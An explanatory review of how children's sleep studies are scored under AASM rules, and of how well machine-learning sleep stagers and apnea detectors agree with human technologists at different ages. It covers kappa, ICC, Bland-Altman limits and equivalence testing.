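# Reliability and safety of machine-learning systems that score children's sleep studies and detect apnea

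## What does a child's sleep study record, and how do clinicians score it?

A sleep study, or polysomnography (PSG), records a patient's brain activity, eye movement, muscle tone, airflow, breathing effort, blood oxygen and heart rhythm overnight. Physicians usually order one for a child to find out whether the child has obstructive sleep apnea. Technologists, the staff who run and read these recordings, have long scored them by eye, labeling the stages of sleep and the times when breathing stopped or weakened. Physicians base diagnoses on the results. Automated sleep scoring uses software to assign the same labels.

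In obstructive sleep apnea (OSA), the upper airway repeatedly narrows or closes during sleep while the child keeps trying to breathe. This can lower blood oxygen and break up sleep. *Validation of the Somnolyzer 24×7 automatic scoring system in children* (Boira, Esteban and colleagues, 2025) identifies enlarged tonsils and adenoids as the most common cause. Other children with OSA have an unusually shaped face or jaw, a neuromuscular disease, or a condition such as Down syndrome or Prader-Willi syndrome, with or without large tonsils. Obesity is a growing risk factor. The paper also links childhood OSA to problems with behavior and learning, delayed growth, and cardiovascular and metabolic disease.

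Estimates of how many children have OSA usually fall between 1 and 4%, the range given in both Boira and colleagues and the 2023 review *Diagnosis and Treatment of Sleep Apnea in Children*. A 2025 review, *Orthodontic Perspectives in the Interdisciplinary Management of Pediatric Obstructive Sleep Apnea*, gives 1.2 to 5.7%, with a peak between the ages of 2 and 8. It also reports OSA in up to 36% of children with obesity and 30 to 63% of those with Down syndrome.

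*Obstructive sleep apnea in children* (Ingolfsdottir, Hrolfsdottir and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the general population in and around Akureyri, Iceland, reports figures far above these. The team tested 371 children aged 4 to 9 at home and found moderate or severe OSA in 22.7% of them on the worse of two nights, or 17.5% when they averaged the nights. The results call for caution because the team used a ring that estimates breathing events from pulse and oxygen signals, not PSG. Parents also volunteered their children, who made up 29% of the age group in the area, and one of the authors works for the ring's manufacturer. About 43% of overweight children had moderate or severe OSA, against 17% of children of healthy weight, and these doubts apply less to this comparison within the sample.

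Snoring is a poor guide to which children have OSA. The 2025 review reports that 3 to 26% of children snore habitually, and the 2023 review estimates that only about a fifth of children who snore have OSA. Questionnaires are not reliable either. In Akureyri, a standard 22-item questionnaire for parents identified only 33% of the children whom the ring classed as having OSA, and correctly ruled out OSA in 65% of the rest. Earlier validation work had put those figures at 81% and 87%, so errors by the ring may explain some of the disagreement. Physicians order PSG because it is the reference test for whether a snoring child has OSA and how severe it is, which helps them decide, for example, whether to remove the tonsils and adenoids.

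### What the sensors record

The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM), the US professional body for the field, publishes a manual that specifies which signals to record and how to score them. The AASM lists version 3, released in February 2023, as the current edition, and the laboratories it accredits had to adopt it by the end of that year.

To identify sleep stages, clinicians use electrodes on the scalp to record the brain's electrical activity (the electroencephalogram, or EEG), beside the eyes to record eye movement, and on the chin to record muscle tone. The EEG also shows arousals, which are abrupt shifts toward waking that last at least three seconds and that the child often doesn't remember. Other electrodes record heart rhythm and leg movement, and a camera films the child.

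Sleep studies measure airflow with two sensors because each has limitations, as Berry, Budhiraja and colleagues (2012) explained for an AASM task force in *Rules for Scoring Respiratory Events in Sleep*. A thermal sensor under the nose and in front of the mouth responds to the temperature difference between inhaled and exhaled air. It detects breathing through either the nose or the mouth, so it is recommended for apneas, in which airflow nearly stops. A small tube at the nostrils measures nasal pressure and is recommended for hypopneas, in which airflow falls only partly. Its signal shrinks when a child breathes through the mouth. The signal also varies with the square of the flow, which exaggerates reductions. If flow falls to 30% of normal, the signal falls to 9%, and a hypopnea can be mistaken for an apnea. Taking the square root of the signal largely corrects this. A flattened top on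 each inhalation in the nasal pressure trace suggests a narrowed airway.

Stretchable belts around the chest and abdomen show whether the child is trying to breathe. Clinicians use them to distinguish obstructive events, in which the child tries to breathe against a blocked airway, from central events, in which the effort stops. During an obstruction, the chest and abdomen often move in opposite directions. Berry and colleagues noted that the movement recorded by the belts is only an indirect sign of effort. Pressure in the esophagus measures effort directly, but laboratories rarely record it.

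An oximeter measures blood oxygen through the skin. Pediatric laboratories also routinely measure carbon dioxide in exhaled air, because breathing too shallowly for a long time (hypoventilation) can raise carbon dioxide without producing separate events. In children, but not in adults, clinicians may also use the exhaled carbon dioxide signal in place of a failed thermal sensor. In one large infant study that Berry and colleagues reviewed, the signal showed 182 of the 196 apneas that other sensors had detected. A blocked tube or mouth breathing can make the signal unreliable, and small puffs of exhaled air can make an apnea look like breathing.

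AASM's *Summary of Updates in Version 3* (2023) changes the reporting of snoring in children from optional to recommended. It also adds a recommendation that recording systems be able to display the raw signals, so that a person can review them, score them by hand or edit automated scoring.

### How scorers assign sleep stages

A scorer divides the recording into 30-second epochs and assigns each epoch one of five labels, so an eight-hour recording requires 960 decisions.

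- Wake: with the eyes closed, a regular rhythm appears at the back of the head. In adults it runs at about 8 to 13 cycles per second.
- N1, the lightest sleep: that rhythm gives way to weaker activity of mixed frequencies, and the eyes may roll slowly.
- N2: the EEG shows sleep spindles, which are short bursts of faster waves, or K-complexes, which are single large waves that stand out from the background.
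- N3, or deep sleep: large slow waves take up at least a fifth of the epoch.
- REM sleep: the EEG looks much like N1, but the eyes dart about and chin muscle tone drops to its lowest level.

These descriptions fit adults best. A child's brain is still forming, insulating and pruning its connections, and the EEG changes as it develops. The rhythm at the back of the head runs at only about 4 cycles per second at three or four months of age, reaches roughly 8 by the age of three, and approaches the typical adult rate of 10 in adolescence. Its older name, alpha rhythm, strictly means 8 to 13 cycles per second, which a healthy infant does not reach. In version 3, the AASM changed the main term to "posterior dominant rhythm" and added a note on the typical ranges by age. Slow waves in young children are often several times larger than the 75 microvolts that the N3 rule requires, and they shrink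 through the teenage years. The same label can therefore cover quite different signals in a four-year-old and a forty-year-old, which makes scoring children harder for any program trained on adult recordings.

In the first two months after term, spindles, K-complexes and mature slow waves have not yet appeared, so scorers cannot tell N1, N2 and N3 apart. Instead, they score each epoch as wake, non-REM sleep, REM sleep or, when its features are mixed, a transitional stage. They rely heavily on whether the baby's eyes are open, whether the baby is sucking or making facial twitches, and whether breathing is regular, so version 3 advises staff to keep the camera on the infant's face and body.

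Age here means age past term, according to AASM's *Scoring of Sleep and Associated Events FAQs*, because brain development follows time since conception more closely than time since birth. A ten-week-old born eight weeks early is two weeks past term, so scorers would use the infant rules.

### How scorers mark breathing events

A respiratory event is an apnea or a hypopnea. Berry and colleagues published the pediatric definitions and the task force's reasons for them. The only change listed for the children's respiratory chapter in version 3 is a new figure.

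For any apnea in a child, the airflow signal must drop by at least 90% from its level before the event. The apnea is obstructive if breathing effort continues throughout, and mixed if effort is missing for one part of the event and present for another. Both types must last at least as long as two of the child's normal breaths. The two parts of a mixed apnea can come in either order. Pediatric specialists on the task force requested this provision because they often saw the part without effort come last.

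Clinicians score central apneas by stricter criteria. The child must make no effort to breathe throughout the pause, and the pause must either last at least 20 seconds or last at least two breaths and lead to an arousal or an oxygen drop of at least 3 percentage points. Healthy infants and children often have brief, harmless pauses in breathing, which would inflate the count if short pauses counted without an arousal or oxygen drop. Under the 2012 rules, a two-breath pause in an infant under one year also counted if the heart rate slowed markedly, but AASM has since revised that criterion.

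A hypopnea is a drop in airflow of at least 30% that lasts two breaths or more and comes with an arousal or a 3-point drop in oxygen saturation. Until 2012 the pediatric threshold was a 50% drop in airflow. The task force that revised the rule lowered the threshold partly to match the adult rule and partly because a smaller drop, such as 40%, could wake a child or lower oxygen and still go uncounted.

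| | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Obstructive apnea | Airflow down 90% for two breaths, with continued effort | Same drop for 10 seconds, with continued effort |
| Central apnea | No effort for 20 seconds, or for two breaths with an arousal or 3-point oxygen drop | No effort for 10 seconds |
| Mixed apnea | Two breaths; effort absent in one part, in either order | 10 seconds; effort absent first, then returns |
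| Hypopnea | Airflow down 30% for two breaths, with an arousal or 3-point oxygen drop | Same, for 10 seconds |
| Hypoventilation | Carbon dioxide above 50 mm Hg for more than 25% of sleep | Above 55 mm Hg for 10 minutes, or a rise of at least 10 to above 50 for 10 minutes |

Of the differences, the two-breath minimum matters most for software. An adult who takes 12 breaths a minute needs 10 seconds to take two breaths, so the two-breath and 10-second rules set about the same minimum. A young child who takes 24 breaths a minute needs only 5 seconds. A program with a fixed 10-second minimum would miss all of that child's events lasting between 5 and 10 seconds, however far oxygen fell.

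Measuring an event's length in breaths requires deciding what the child's normal breathing is, and laboratories have had to set their own rules for this. *Scoring respiratory events*, the scoring instructions for a large trial of tonsil and adenoid removal known as CHAT, required scorers to measure two breaths during the night's first period of N3 and never to accept a duration under 5 seconds. CHAT scorers also used the older 50% threshold for hypopneas, so a program trained on their labels would have learned a narrower definition than the current one.

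Published validation studies also vary. Boira and colleagues, who cite the AASM manual, describe an obstructive apnea as requiring an arousal or an oxygen drop of 3 points or more. The AASM rule has no such condition, and the CHAT instructions expressly exclude one. If scorers applied the description literally, they would miss some short obstructive apneas. Before comparing error rates from two studies, a reader has to check that both teams defined events the same way.

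The pediatric rules cover everyone under 18, but AASM's FAQs describe adult breathing criteria as optional from age 13. For adolescents, the choice of rules can affect the diagnosis. Berry and colleagues cite one study in which healthy adolescents had significantly more events per hour under pediatric rules, and another in which those rules would have led to significantly more diagnoses among adolescents with suspected OSA. Both studies compared the rules as they stood before the 2012 revision brought the two hypopnea definitions together, so the difference is probably smaller today. Some task force members wanted pediatric rules for all patients under 18, but the group could not reach a consensus.

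### From events to a grade of severity

Clinicians summarize the night's events with the apnea-hypopnea index (AHI), the number of apneas and hypopneas per hour of sleep. The obstructive apnea-hypopnea index (OAHI) leaves out central events. Clinicians commonly use it to grade OSA in children because central events are weak evidence of a blocked airway.

Suppose a child sleeps for eight hours and has 8 obstructive apneas, 16 obstructive hypopneas and 24 central apneas. The AHI is 48 divided by 8, or 6. The OAHI excludes the central apneas, so it is 24 divided by 8, or 3.

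In practice, the OAHI can include central hypopneas, because the AASM makes it optional to classify hypopneas as obstructive or central, and most laboratories that skip this step count all of them in the OAHI. Reporting a separate index for central apneas is also optional. Sleep staging affects the indices too, because the number of events is divided by time asleep. If a scorer or a program labels an hour of wakefulness as sleep, the index falls even though the child's breathing was the same.

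Clinicians usually grade a child's OSA as mild from 1 to 5 events per hour, moderate from 5 to 10, and severe above 10. The conventional adult cut-offs are 5, 15 and 30. An index of 12 therefore means severe OSA in a child but mild OSA in an adult, and software that applied adult grades to a child's study would badly understate the severity even if it counted every event correctly. The low pediatric cut-offs also leave little room for counting errors. Over eight hours of sleep, eight events are enough to reach the mild range, and technologists often disagree by a few events on the same recording.

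Not everyone uses the same bands. Ingolfsdottir and colleagues, for example, counted anything below 2 as normal. A cut-off is also hard to interpret without knowing how events were defined. Berry and colleagues cite a general community sample in which the median AHI was almost twice as high when hypopneas required a 3-point oxygen drop instead of a 4-point drop.

Scoring software uses the same signals. It excludes stretches that movement or loose sensors have spoiled, and uses a trained neural network, fixed rules or both to assign a stage to each epoch and mark the respiratory events. It then calculates the indices for a clinician to review. Some products, including the Somnolyzer system that Boira and colleagues tested, also color each part of the staging green, yellow or red to show the program's confidence.

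## How is software compared with clinicians who disagree among themselves?

Sleep stages cannot be checked against an independent measurement, the way an oximeter can be checked against a blood sample. An epoch is N2 because a trained person judges that it meets the AASM manual's rules for N2. Scoring breathing events also requires judgment, although it relies partly on measured quantities. Developers therefore test software against human scoring, called the reference scoring, and the result depends on who did that scoring and how well those people agree.

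### Whose scoring serves as the reference

The easiest reference to obtain is the scoring a hospital already has on file. *Evaluation of automated pediatric sleep stage classification using U-Sleep* (Kevat, Steinkey and colleagues, 2024) used 3,114 children's sleep studies from one center, where a nurse had staged each recording overnight and a physician had revised the result. Such a reference can be very large and reflects ordinary care, but it also contains one team's habits and mistakes. When software disagrees with it, readers cannot tell from the numbers alone which was wrong.

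A majority vote among several scorers removes many individual mistakes. For a second test, Kevat and colleagues used 50 excerpts, each 95 minutes long, from a quality exercise for pediatric sleep centers. Between 6 and 24 trained scorers had staged each excerpt, and the most common label for each epoch became the reference. Nikkonen, Somaskandhan and colleagues (2023), in *Multicentre sleep‐stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project*, used the same method with 50 adult recordings and ten scorers from seven centers. If five scorers chose wake, three N1 and two N2, the epoch counted as wake, although half the panel disagreed. The team broke ties using an arbitrary order of stages.

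Agreement with a majority tends to be higher than agreement with one person. In the adult recordings, two scorers gave an epoch the same label 79% of the time on average, but the average scorer agreed with the majority 86% of the time. Personal quirks affect the majority label less, and each scorer's own vote counts toward it. Comparing a program's agreement with a majority to the agreement between two individuals would therefore be unfair. People and software need to be tested against the same reference, preferably one that leaves out the vote of the person being tested.

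Researchers can also train a panel of scorers to agree before the main scoring begins. In *Automated sleep stage and event detection algorithms using quality-controlled polysomnography annotations*, Kaneda, Ogaki and colleagues (2026) had four scorers from four institutions score practice recordings, review disagreements with a lead scorer and rescore, in up to about four rounds. The target was at least 85% agreement with the lead scorer on every stage in every recording, or 80% for some patients with suspected sleep apnea, and about 80% on breathing events. Training the panel gives software a consistent standard to learn from and be tested against. But the panel learns to agree with its lead scorer, who may interpret the rules differently from other laboratories. Kaneda and colleagues also measured human agreement partly on the practice recordings, which may have raised the measured agreement.

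### Agreement on labels: Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement on sleep stages is the percentage of epochs that get the same label from both scorers. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Suppose two scorers each label 5% of the night wake, 5% N1, 40% N2, 30% N3 and 20% REM. If they handed out labels at random in those proportions, both would choose N2 in 0.40 × 0.40, or 16%, of epochs. Adding up all five stages, they would agree about 30% of the time. Cohen's kappa removes this part:

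κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. With 85% observed and 30% expected, kappa is (0.85 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or 0.79. The scorers achieved 79% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

Real scoring of children's sleep is very close to this example. In *Validation of manually scored multichannel frontal electroencephalography against polysomnography* (Sigurdardottir, Pitkänen and colleagues, 2025), two technologists staged the same 10 nights from children aged 10 to 13. They agreed on 84.6% of epochs, with a kappa of 0.78.

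For larger panels, researchers use Fleiss' kappa. The formula is the same, but pₒ is the share of scorer pairs that agree, averaged over all epochs, and pₑ is calculated from all the scorers' pooled labels.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label dominates. *Temporal and sleep stage‐dependent agreement in manual scoring of respiratory events* (Pitkänen, Pitkänen and colleagues, 2024) used the same 50 adult recordings as Nikkonen and colleagues, again with ten scorers, and compared the marks for breathing events second by second. Pairs of scorers agreed on 94% of seconds, but kappa was only 0.32. Most seconds contain no event, so chance alone would have produced agreement of about 91%.

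Percent agreement is even less useful in children, who usually have fewer events. If a child has three 10-second events an hour, a program that marked nothing would agree with the reference on more than 99% of seconds but have a kappa of 0. Because kappa depends on how common each label is, two studies with different patients can report different kappas even if their scorers were equally careful.

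### Matching breathing events one by one

To check individual events, a researcher has to decide when two marks refer to the same event. Kaneda and colleagues divided the time that both marks covered by the time that either covered, and accepted a match if the ratio was at least 0.3. If the reference marks an event at 0 to 20 seconds and the software marks it at 3 to 23, the marks share 17 of 23 seconds, a ratio of 0.74, so they match. If the software is also 3 seconds late on a young child's 5-second event, the marks share only 2 of 8 seconds, a ratio of 0.25, and the researcher counts both a missed event and a false one. A rule that works well for adults can therefore fail to match young children's shorter events because of small timing errors.

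After matching, the researcher counts true positives (TP, matched events), false negatives (FN, reference events that the software missed) and false positives (FP, software events with no match in the reference):

sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP)

If a child has 20 reference events and the software marks 30, of which 18 match, sensitivity is 18/20, or 90%. Positive predictive value is 18/30, or 60%. Engineers call these recall and precision and often combine them in an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.72 in this example. Specificity, which medical studies usually report with sensitivity, is hard to calculate for events because there is no natural way to count events that did not happen.

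Matching individual events reveals errors that the hourly index hides, because a program that misses ten events and marks ten false ones still reports the correct index. In five adult recordings that all four of Kaneda and colleagues' scorers had marked, the software's sensitivity was 94%, but its positive predictive value was only 65%. The individual scorers had sensitivities of 82 to 91% and positive predictive values of 84 to 92%.

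The same recordings show that a program can reach "human level" because the humans it is compared with disagree a lot. The software's F1 score was 0.77, below the trained scorers' 0.84 to 0.89. Kaneda and colleagues compared this with an earlier study in which a program scored about 0.57 and its human scorers 0.52 to 0.58. By the usual standard, the earlier program matched humans and the newer one did not, although the newer one agreed far better with its reference. The sample was small, with five recordings, all from men, and the two studies used different data.

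### Comparing the indices

Many studies compare the AHI or OAHI from software with a human scorer's. They often report Pearson's correlation, which can be very misleading. Suppose three children have 2, 4 and 6 events per hour, and the software reports 4, 8 and 12. The correlation is a perfect 1 because it measures only how closely the points follow a straight line. But the software has moved the second child from mild to moderate OSA and the third from moderate to severe.

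The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) can take such errors into account. In the version that measures absolute agreement, it is the share of all variation that comes from real differences between patients:

ICC = patient variance / (patient variance + scorer variance + error variance)

Scorer variance measures how much some scorers tend to count more than others, and error variance is the rest. The ICC for the three children above is about 0.46.

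The ICC has its own weakness, because it rises when the patients differ more from one another, even if the scorers are no more accurate. Suppose scoring errors have a standard deviation of 2 events per hour, and no scorer counts consistently high or low. In a group whose true indices have a standard deviation of 15, the ICC is 225 / (225 + 4), or 0.98. In a group of mostly mild cases with a standard deviation of 3, it is 9 / (9 + 4), or 0.69.

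Two scorers can also have a high ICC and still differ by an amount that matters in a child. The National Sleep Research Resource, a US archive of sleep recordings, publishes a reliability check from the CHAT trial in which two scorers read the same 10 children's studies. The ICC for the AHI was 0.985, but one scorer averaged 12.8 events per hour and the other 14.4. The difference of 1.6 is larger than the normal range for a child, which ends at 1.

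Bland-Altman analysis gives the error in events per hour. For each patient, the researcher subtracts the reference index from the software's index. The average of these differences is the bias, and the limits of agreement show how far they spread:

limits of agreement = bias ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

If the differences roughly follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie within these limits. Suppose a study of 100 children finds no bias and a standard deviation of 2 events per hour. The limits are then −3.9 and +3.9 events per hour. When the software reports 4 events per hour, the reference could plausibly be anything from about 0 to 8, a range that includes normal, mild and moderate results.

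Many papers instead emphasize the confidence interval of the average difference, which is much narrower. Its width is proportional to the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients, so in this example it runs from −0.4 to +0.4. With 10,000 children it would shrink to ±0.04, while the limits of agreement for a single child would still be ±3.9. A physician reading one child's report needs the limits of agreement, because the confidence interval describes only how precisely the study estimated the average error.

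Boira and colleagues had three experts score 75 children's sleep studies and reported an average difference between experts of 0.04 events per hour, with a confidence interval from −0.27 to 0.30. The experts' differences therefore nearly canceled out across the group. The paper also reports its comparison with Somnolyzer as an average difference with a confidence interval. Both intervals are for the group average, so the difference for one child could fall outside them.

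Kaneda and colleagues reported limits of agreement of about ±15 events per hour for the AHI in adults with suspected sleep apnea, again with almost no bias. Those patients averaged 41 events per hour, so these limits do not apply to children. Errors usually grow with the number of events, so a single pair of limits for a mixed group can be too wide for mild cases and too narrow for severe ones.

### How far human scorers agree

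The table compares the main human results for children with those for adults. The studies differ in their patients, panels and methods, so small differences between the columns mean little.

| | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep stages | Sigurdardottir and colleagues: kappa 0.78 between two scorers. Kevat and colleagues: median kappa 0.78 between trained scorers and the majority | Nikkonen and colleagues: kappa 0.71 among ten scorers |
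| N1 alone | Sigurdardottir and colleagues: 33% agreement | Nikkonen and colleagues: kappa 0.41 |
| REM alone | Sigurdardottir and colleagues: 91% agreement | Nikkonen and colleagues: kappa 0.86 |
| Arousals | Boira and colleagues: ICC 0.68 to 0.94 for arousals per hour | Kaneda and colleagues: F1 score 0.77 to 0.83 for individual arousals |
| Apneas and hypopneas per hour | Boira and colleagues: ICC 0.93 to 0.98 | Pitkänen and colleagues: ICC 0.93 |
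| Hypopneas per hour | Boira and colleagues: ICC 0.27 to 0.75 | Pitkänen and colleagues: ICC 0.86 |

Scorers disagree most about stage N1 at every age. In the adult recordings, one scorer marked three times as much N1 as another. The majority label was N1 in 7% of epochs, but all ten scorers chose N1 in only 0.3%. Across all stages, the ten agreed unanimously on 48% of epochs. Pairs who worked at the same center had kappas of 0.78 to 0.85, while the pair that agreed least had a kappa of 0.58, so local habits probably explain part of the disagreement.

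Clinicians also disagree with their own earlier scoring. When Sigurdardottir and colleagues had their two technologists rescore the same children's sleep studies at least two weeks later, the technologists' kappas with their own first scoring were 0.82 and 0.85. A program that agreed with one of them much more closely than that would probably be reproducing that person's scoring habits.

Other panels give quite different benchmarks. *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring* reports a kappa of 0.93 among three experts who staged 30 recordings. Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman (2022), in *Computer-assisted analysis of polysomnographic recordings improves inter-scorer associated agreement and scoring times*, cite a range of 0.46 to 0.89 from earlier work. A developer can therefore find a published human figure low enough for almost any program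 to match.

The evidence for children is limited. Sigurdardottir and colleagues knew of only one other study that tested the reliability of manual staging in children, and it used the same group. Fewer than a quarter of the children in their sample had an AHI of 1 or more, and sleep in children with OSA is probably harder to score because it changes stage often. In the 10 CHAT recordings, the ICC for the share of deep sleep was 0.75, but the confidence interval (0.27 to 0.93) is too wide to tell whether the scorers agreed well or poorly.

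Scorers' agreement on arousals varies with the setting. The two CHAT scorers had an ICC of 0.94 for arousals per hour. *Methods for home-based self-applied polysomnography* gives 0.89 for 45 adult recordings, but only 0.68 for arousals during REM sleep. Disagreement about arousals also affects the AHI, because a drop in airflow can count as a hypopnea if an arousal accompanies it.

Despite the high ICCs for the AHI, scorers disagreed enough that it would affect diagnosis. Pitkänen and colleagues found that all ten scorers agreed on the severity grade for only 34% of the adults. Depending on the scorer, between 26% and 52% of the group were graded as having no sleep apnea. In 22% of the scorings, the AHI was within one event per hour of a severity cut-off. Pediatric cut-offs are closer together, so the same scoring differences could change the severity grade for a larger share of children.

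Most of that disagreement was about whether an event had happened. At least one scorer marked an event in 5,307 places, but half the panel or more did so in only 40% of them. When scorers marked the same event, their start times differed by a median of 1 second and their end times by a median of 6 seconds.

The experts in Boira and colleagues' study agreed closely on the total index but poorly on hypopneas. They may have disagreed about whether some events were hypopneas or apneas, which would change the separate counts but not the total. This disagreement would not show up in a study that reported only the total.

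Some of the agreement between human scorers also comes from software. Pitkänen and colleagues' scorers corrected an automatic draft, as many laboratories do. Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman cite a study in which the kappa between scorers rose from 0.76 to 0.99 when the scorers edited automatic staging instead of working by hand. People who start from the same draft may leave the same mistakes in place. A fair human benchmark needs scorers who cannot see the software's output or one another's work.

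The quality of the reference scoring also affects how well software appears to perform. In Kevat and colleagues' study, the staging program U-Sleep had a median kappa of 0.79 against the expert majority in a quality exercise, but 0.69 against ordinary clinical scoring. The team suspected that scorers pay closer attention during a quality exercise. The two sets of recordings also came from different children, so the reference may not explain the whole gap.

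### Testing for equivalence

Researchers sometimes wrongly conclude that software matches clinicians because a statistical test found no significant difference between them. A small or noisy study can miss a large difference. In equivalence testing, the researcher chooses the largest acceptable difference, called the margin, and assumes that the true difference is at least that large unless the data rule this out.

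The usual method uses two one-sided tests. One has to show that the software's result is no more than the margin below the human result, and the other that it is no more than the margin above it. At the usual 5% threshold, both tests succeed if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin on either side of zero.

How much a pass means depends on the margin. A researcher who chooses the margin after seeing the data can always make it wide enough for the software to pass. The margin should also have a clinical basis, such as the largest error in the OAHI that would not change a decision about surgery. Clinicians have to agree on that number before the study begins, because it cannot be derived from statistics.

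Kevat and colleagues set their margin at 0.13, the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half) of the trained scorers' kappas, and U-Sleep passed. With a margin set this way, the test becomes easier to pass the more the scorers disagree. In the same exercise, scorers still in training had a median kappa of 0.73, against 0.78 for trained scorers. That gap is well inside the margin, so trainees could have passed the test as equivalent to trained staff.

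Software that is equivalent on average can also be inaccurate for an individual child. In the earlier example of 100 children, the 90% confidence interval for the average difference is about ±0.3 events per hour. The software would easily pass an equivalence test with a margin of 1, although its error for individual children can be nearly 4. For decisions about individuals, the limits of agreement should fit within the margin too.

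### Is it enough to match human agreement?

Boira and colleagues state a common standard, that automated scoring is a valid alternative if it agrees with manual scoring about as well as human scorers agree with each other. This is reasonable up to a point, because physicians already rely on one person's scoring and no program can agree perfectly with people who disagree among themselves. But Sigurdardottir and colleagues point out that clinics accept disagreement on about 20% of epochs without knowing exactly how it affects the measures calculated from those epochs.

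Software and human scorers can have the same average error rate, but their errors can have very different consequences. Human scorers disagree largely on borderline epochs. Nikkonen and colleagues found lower agreement in recordings with more frequent stage changes, and the confusion was mostly between neighboring stages. Many such errors have little effect on the night's totals. Software, by contrast, may score most nights well but misread almost all of another, perhaps because the child's EEG is unusual or a sensor has failed.

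Suppose human scorers have a kappa of 0.78 on each of 50 nights, while a program has 0.80 on 47 nights and 0.40 on the other three. The program's average is also 0.78 and its median is higher than the humans', but it would still stage three children's sleep badly wrong.

Similarly, U-Sleep did clearly worse than the trained scorers on three of Kevat and colleagues' 50 excerpts, whichever EEG electrode it used. The scorers had agreed well with the majority on those three, so the recordings were not impossible to read.

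Baumert, Hartmann and Phan (2023), in *Automatic sleep staging for the young and the old*, found large errors on individual nights in a much bigger sample of 1,232 children aged 4.5 to 10. A neural network trained on children's recordings labeled 88.9% of epochs correctly. But the tested networks' estimates of a child's time awake after first falling asleep, or of the delay before REM sleep, could be off by more than 100%. Small differences can produce large percentage errors when the quantity itself is small. If a child was awake for 4 minutes and the software reports 9, the error is 125%. Even so, Baumert and colleagues judged that errors on single recordings could be unacceptably high however they trained the network. They called for studies to report performance for each recording as well as overall.

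Software may seem to fail on nights that people also score differently. *Fully-automated sleep staging for Parkinson’s disease and isolated REM sleep behavior disorder* describes a check on 31 recordings from patients with those conditions. The researchers had chosen 21 of them because a version of U-Sleep adapted to the site agreed poorly with the original scorer. A new scorer then staged all 31 without seeing either result. The average kappa was 0.54 between the two people and 0.59 between the software and the original scorer. Because the selection favored nights on which the software looked bad, its result is more impressive. However, these patients' sleep is unusually hard to stage, and the result may not apply to children.

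Blind rescoring can also show why software and the reference scoring disagree in children's studies. If a second person rescores the nights where they disagree most and agrees with the reference, the software is at fault. If the second person also disagrees with the reference, the night is ambiguous or the original scoring was poor.

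## How closely does automated sleep staging match clinicians at different ages?

The most detailed results by age come from Boston Children's Hospital. In *Pediatric SleepNet*, Tripathi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on 9,150 of the hospital's overnight recordings and tested it on 3,804 others. The patients ranged from newborns to young adults. The network's average kappa against the technologists' original staging was about 0.49 in infants under six months and 0.72 in patients aged 12 and over.

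Earlier studies covered narrower age ranges and reported better agreement. Phan, Mertins and Baumert (2021), in *Pediatric Automatic Sleep Staging*, trained six networks on 440 recordings from the CHAT trial and tested them on 776 children aged about 5 to 9 who were not in the training data. Averaging the six outputs gave the right label for 88.8% of epochs, with a kappa of 0.85. Somaskandhan, Leppänen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning-based algorithm accurately classifies sleep stages in preadolescent children*, built a network for Icelandic children aged 10 to 13. On 10 nights that two technologists each scored, the network's kappa was 0.76 with one technologist and 0.75 with the other, and the technologists' kappa with each other was 0.78.

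Neither study included children under 5, and the Icelandic group was mostly healthy. Only one of its 115 children had moderate sleep apnea and none had severe apnea. The Boston recordings cover much younger and sicker children.

### How a modern stager works

Pediatric SleepNet uses nine signals: six EEG channels from the front, middle and back of the head, one channel for each eye and one for the chin muscle. The software filters out the 60-cycle hum of US mains electricity, then keeps only frequencies of 0.3 to 35 cycles per second for the brain and eyes and 10 to 100 for the chin. It converts all nine signals to 128 samples per second and reduces the chin signal to an outline of its strength, so that brief bursts of muscle activity stand out.

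Next, the software rescales each channel by subtracting the channel's median for the night and dividing by the interquartile range, so that a typical swing is about the same size in every recording. This removes many differences between amplifiers and between children. It also means the network works with relative sizes, whereas a technologist scoring N3 looks for slow waves of more than 75 microvolts.

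The network stages 35 epochs, or 17.5 minutes, at a time. Each epoch has 3,840 samples per channel, so a segment has 134,400 samples in each of the nine channels. A single epoch is often ambiguous, and the surrounding minutes can help resolve distinctions such as N1 versus REM sleep.

The first half of the network, the encoder, has 12 blocks. Each block slides small filters along the signal to pick out patterns, then shortens the result. Early blocks can detect brief features such as a single sharp wave, and later blocks combine these into longer patterns such as a run of slow waves. The second half, the decoder, has 12 more blocks that stretch the encoder's output back out along the timeline. Direct links from the encoder blocks restore the fine detail that the shortening removed. U-Sleep also uses this design, which is called a U-Net.

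For each epoch, the network assigns a probability to each of the five stages, and the software chooses the most probable one. If N2 has a probability of 0.45 and N1 has 0.40, the software labels the epoch N2, although N1 was almost as likely. Baumert and colleagues recommend that staging programs report their uncertainty for each recording, so that technologists know which recordings to edit or rescore.

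During training, the network stages recordings that technologists have already scored, and an algorithm adjusts the network's 4.8 million parameters to reduce the errors. Tripathi and colleagues weighted the stages according to how common they were, which helps keep a network from ignoring rare stages such as N1. They used another 2,455 recordings to decide when to stop training.

Each patient's recordings appeared in only one of the training, validation and test sets. This matters because networks are more accurate on people whose recordings were used to train them. In Phan and colleagues' study, one network was 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points more accurate on later recordings of children in its training set than on recordings of other children.

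The Boston team first trained the network on patients over one year old. They then made two infant versions by continuing the training, one on 280 recordings from infants aged 6 to 12 months and the other on 613 from younger infants. This method, called fine-tuning, reuses patterns learned from older children when infant recordings are scarce.

### Agreement from infancy to adolescence

The table shows Tripathi and colleagues' results. The last column treats N1, N2 and N3 as a single stage of non-REM sleep.

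| Age | Training recordings | Test recordings | Average kappa, five stages | Average kappa, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 613 | 381 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| 6–12 months | 280 | 284 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 1–2 years | 691 | 261 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 2–3 years | 641 | 230 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 3–4 years | 717 | 240 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 4–5 years | 679 | 217 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 5–6 years | 579 | 262 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
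| 6–12 years | 2,602 | 937 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
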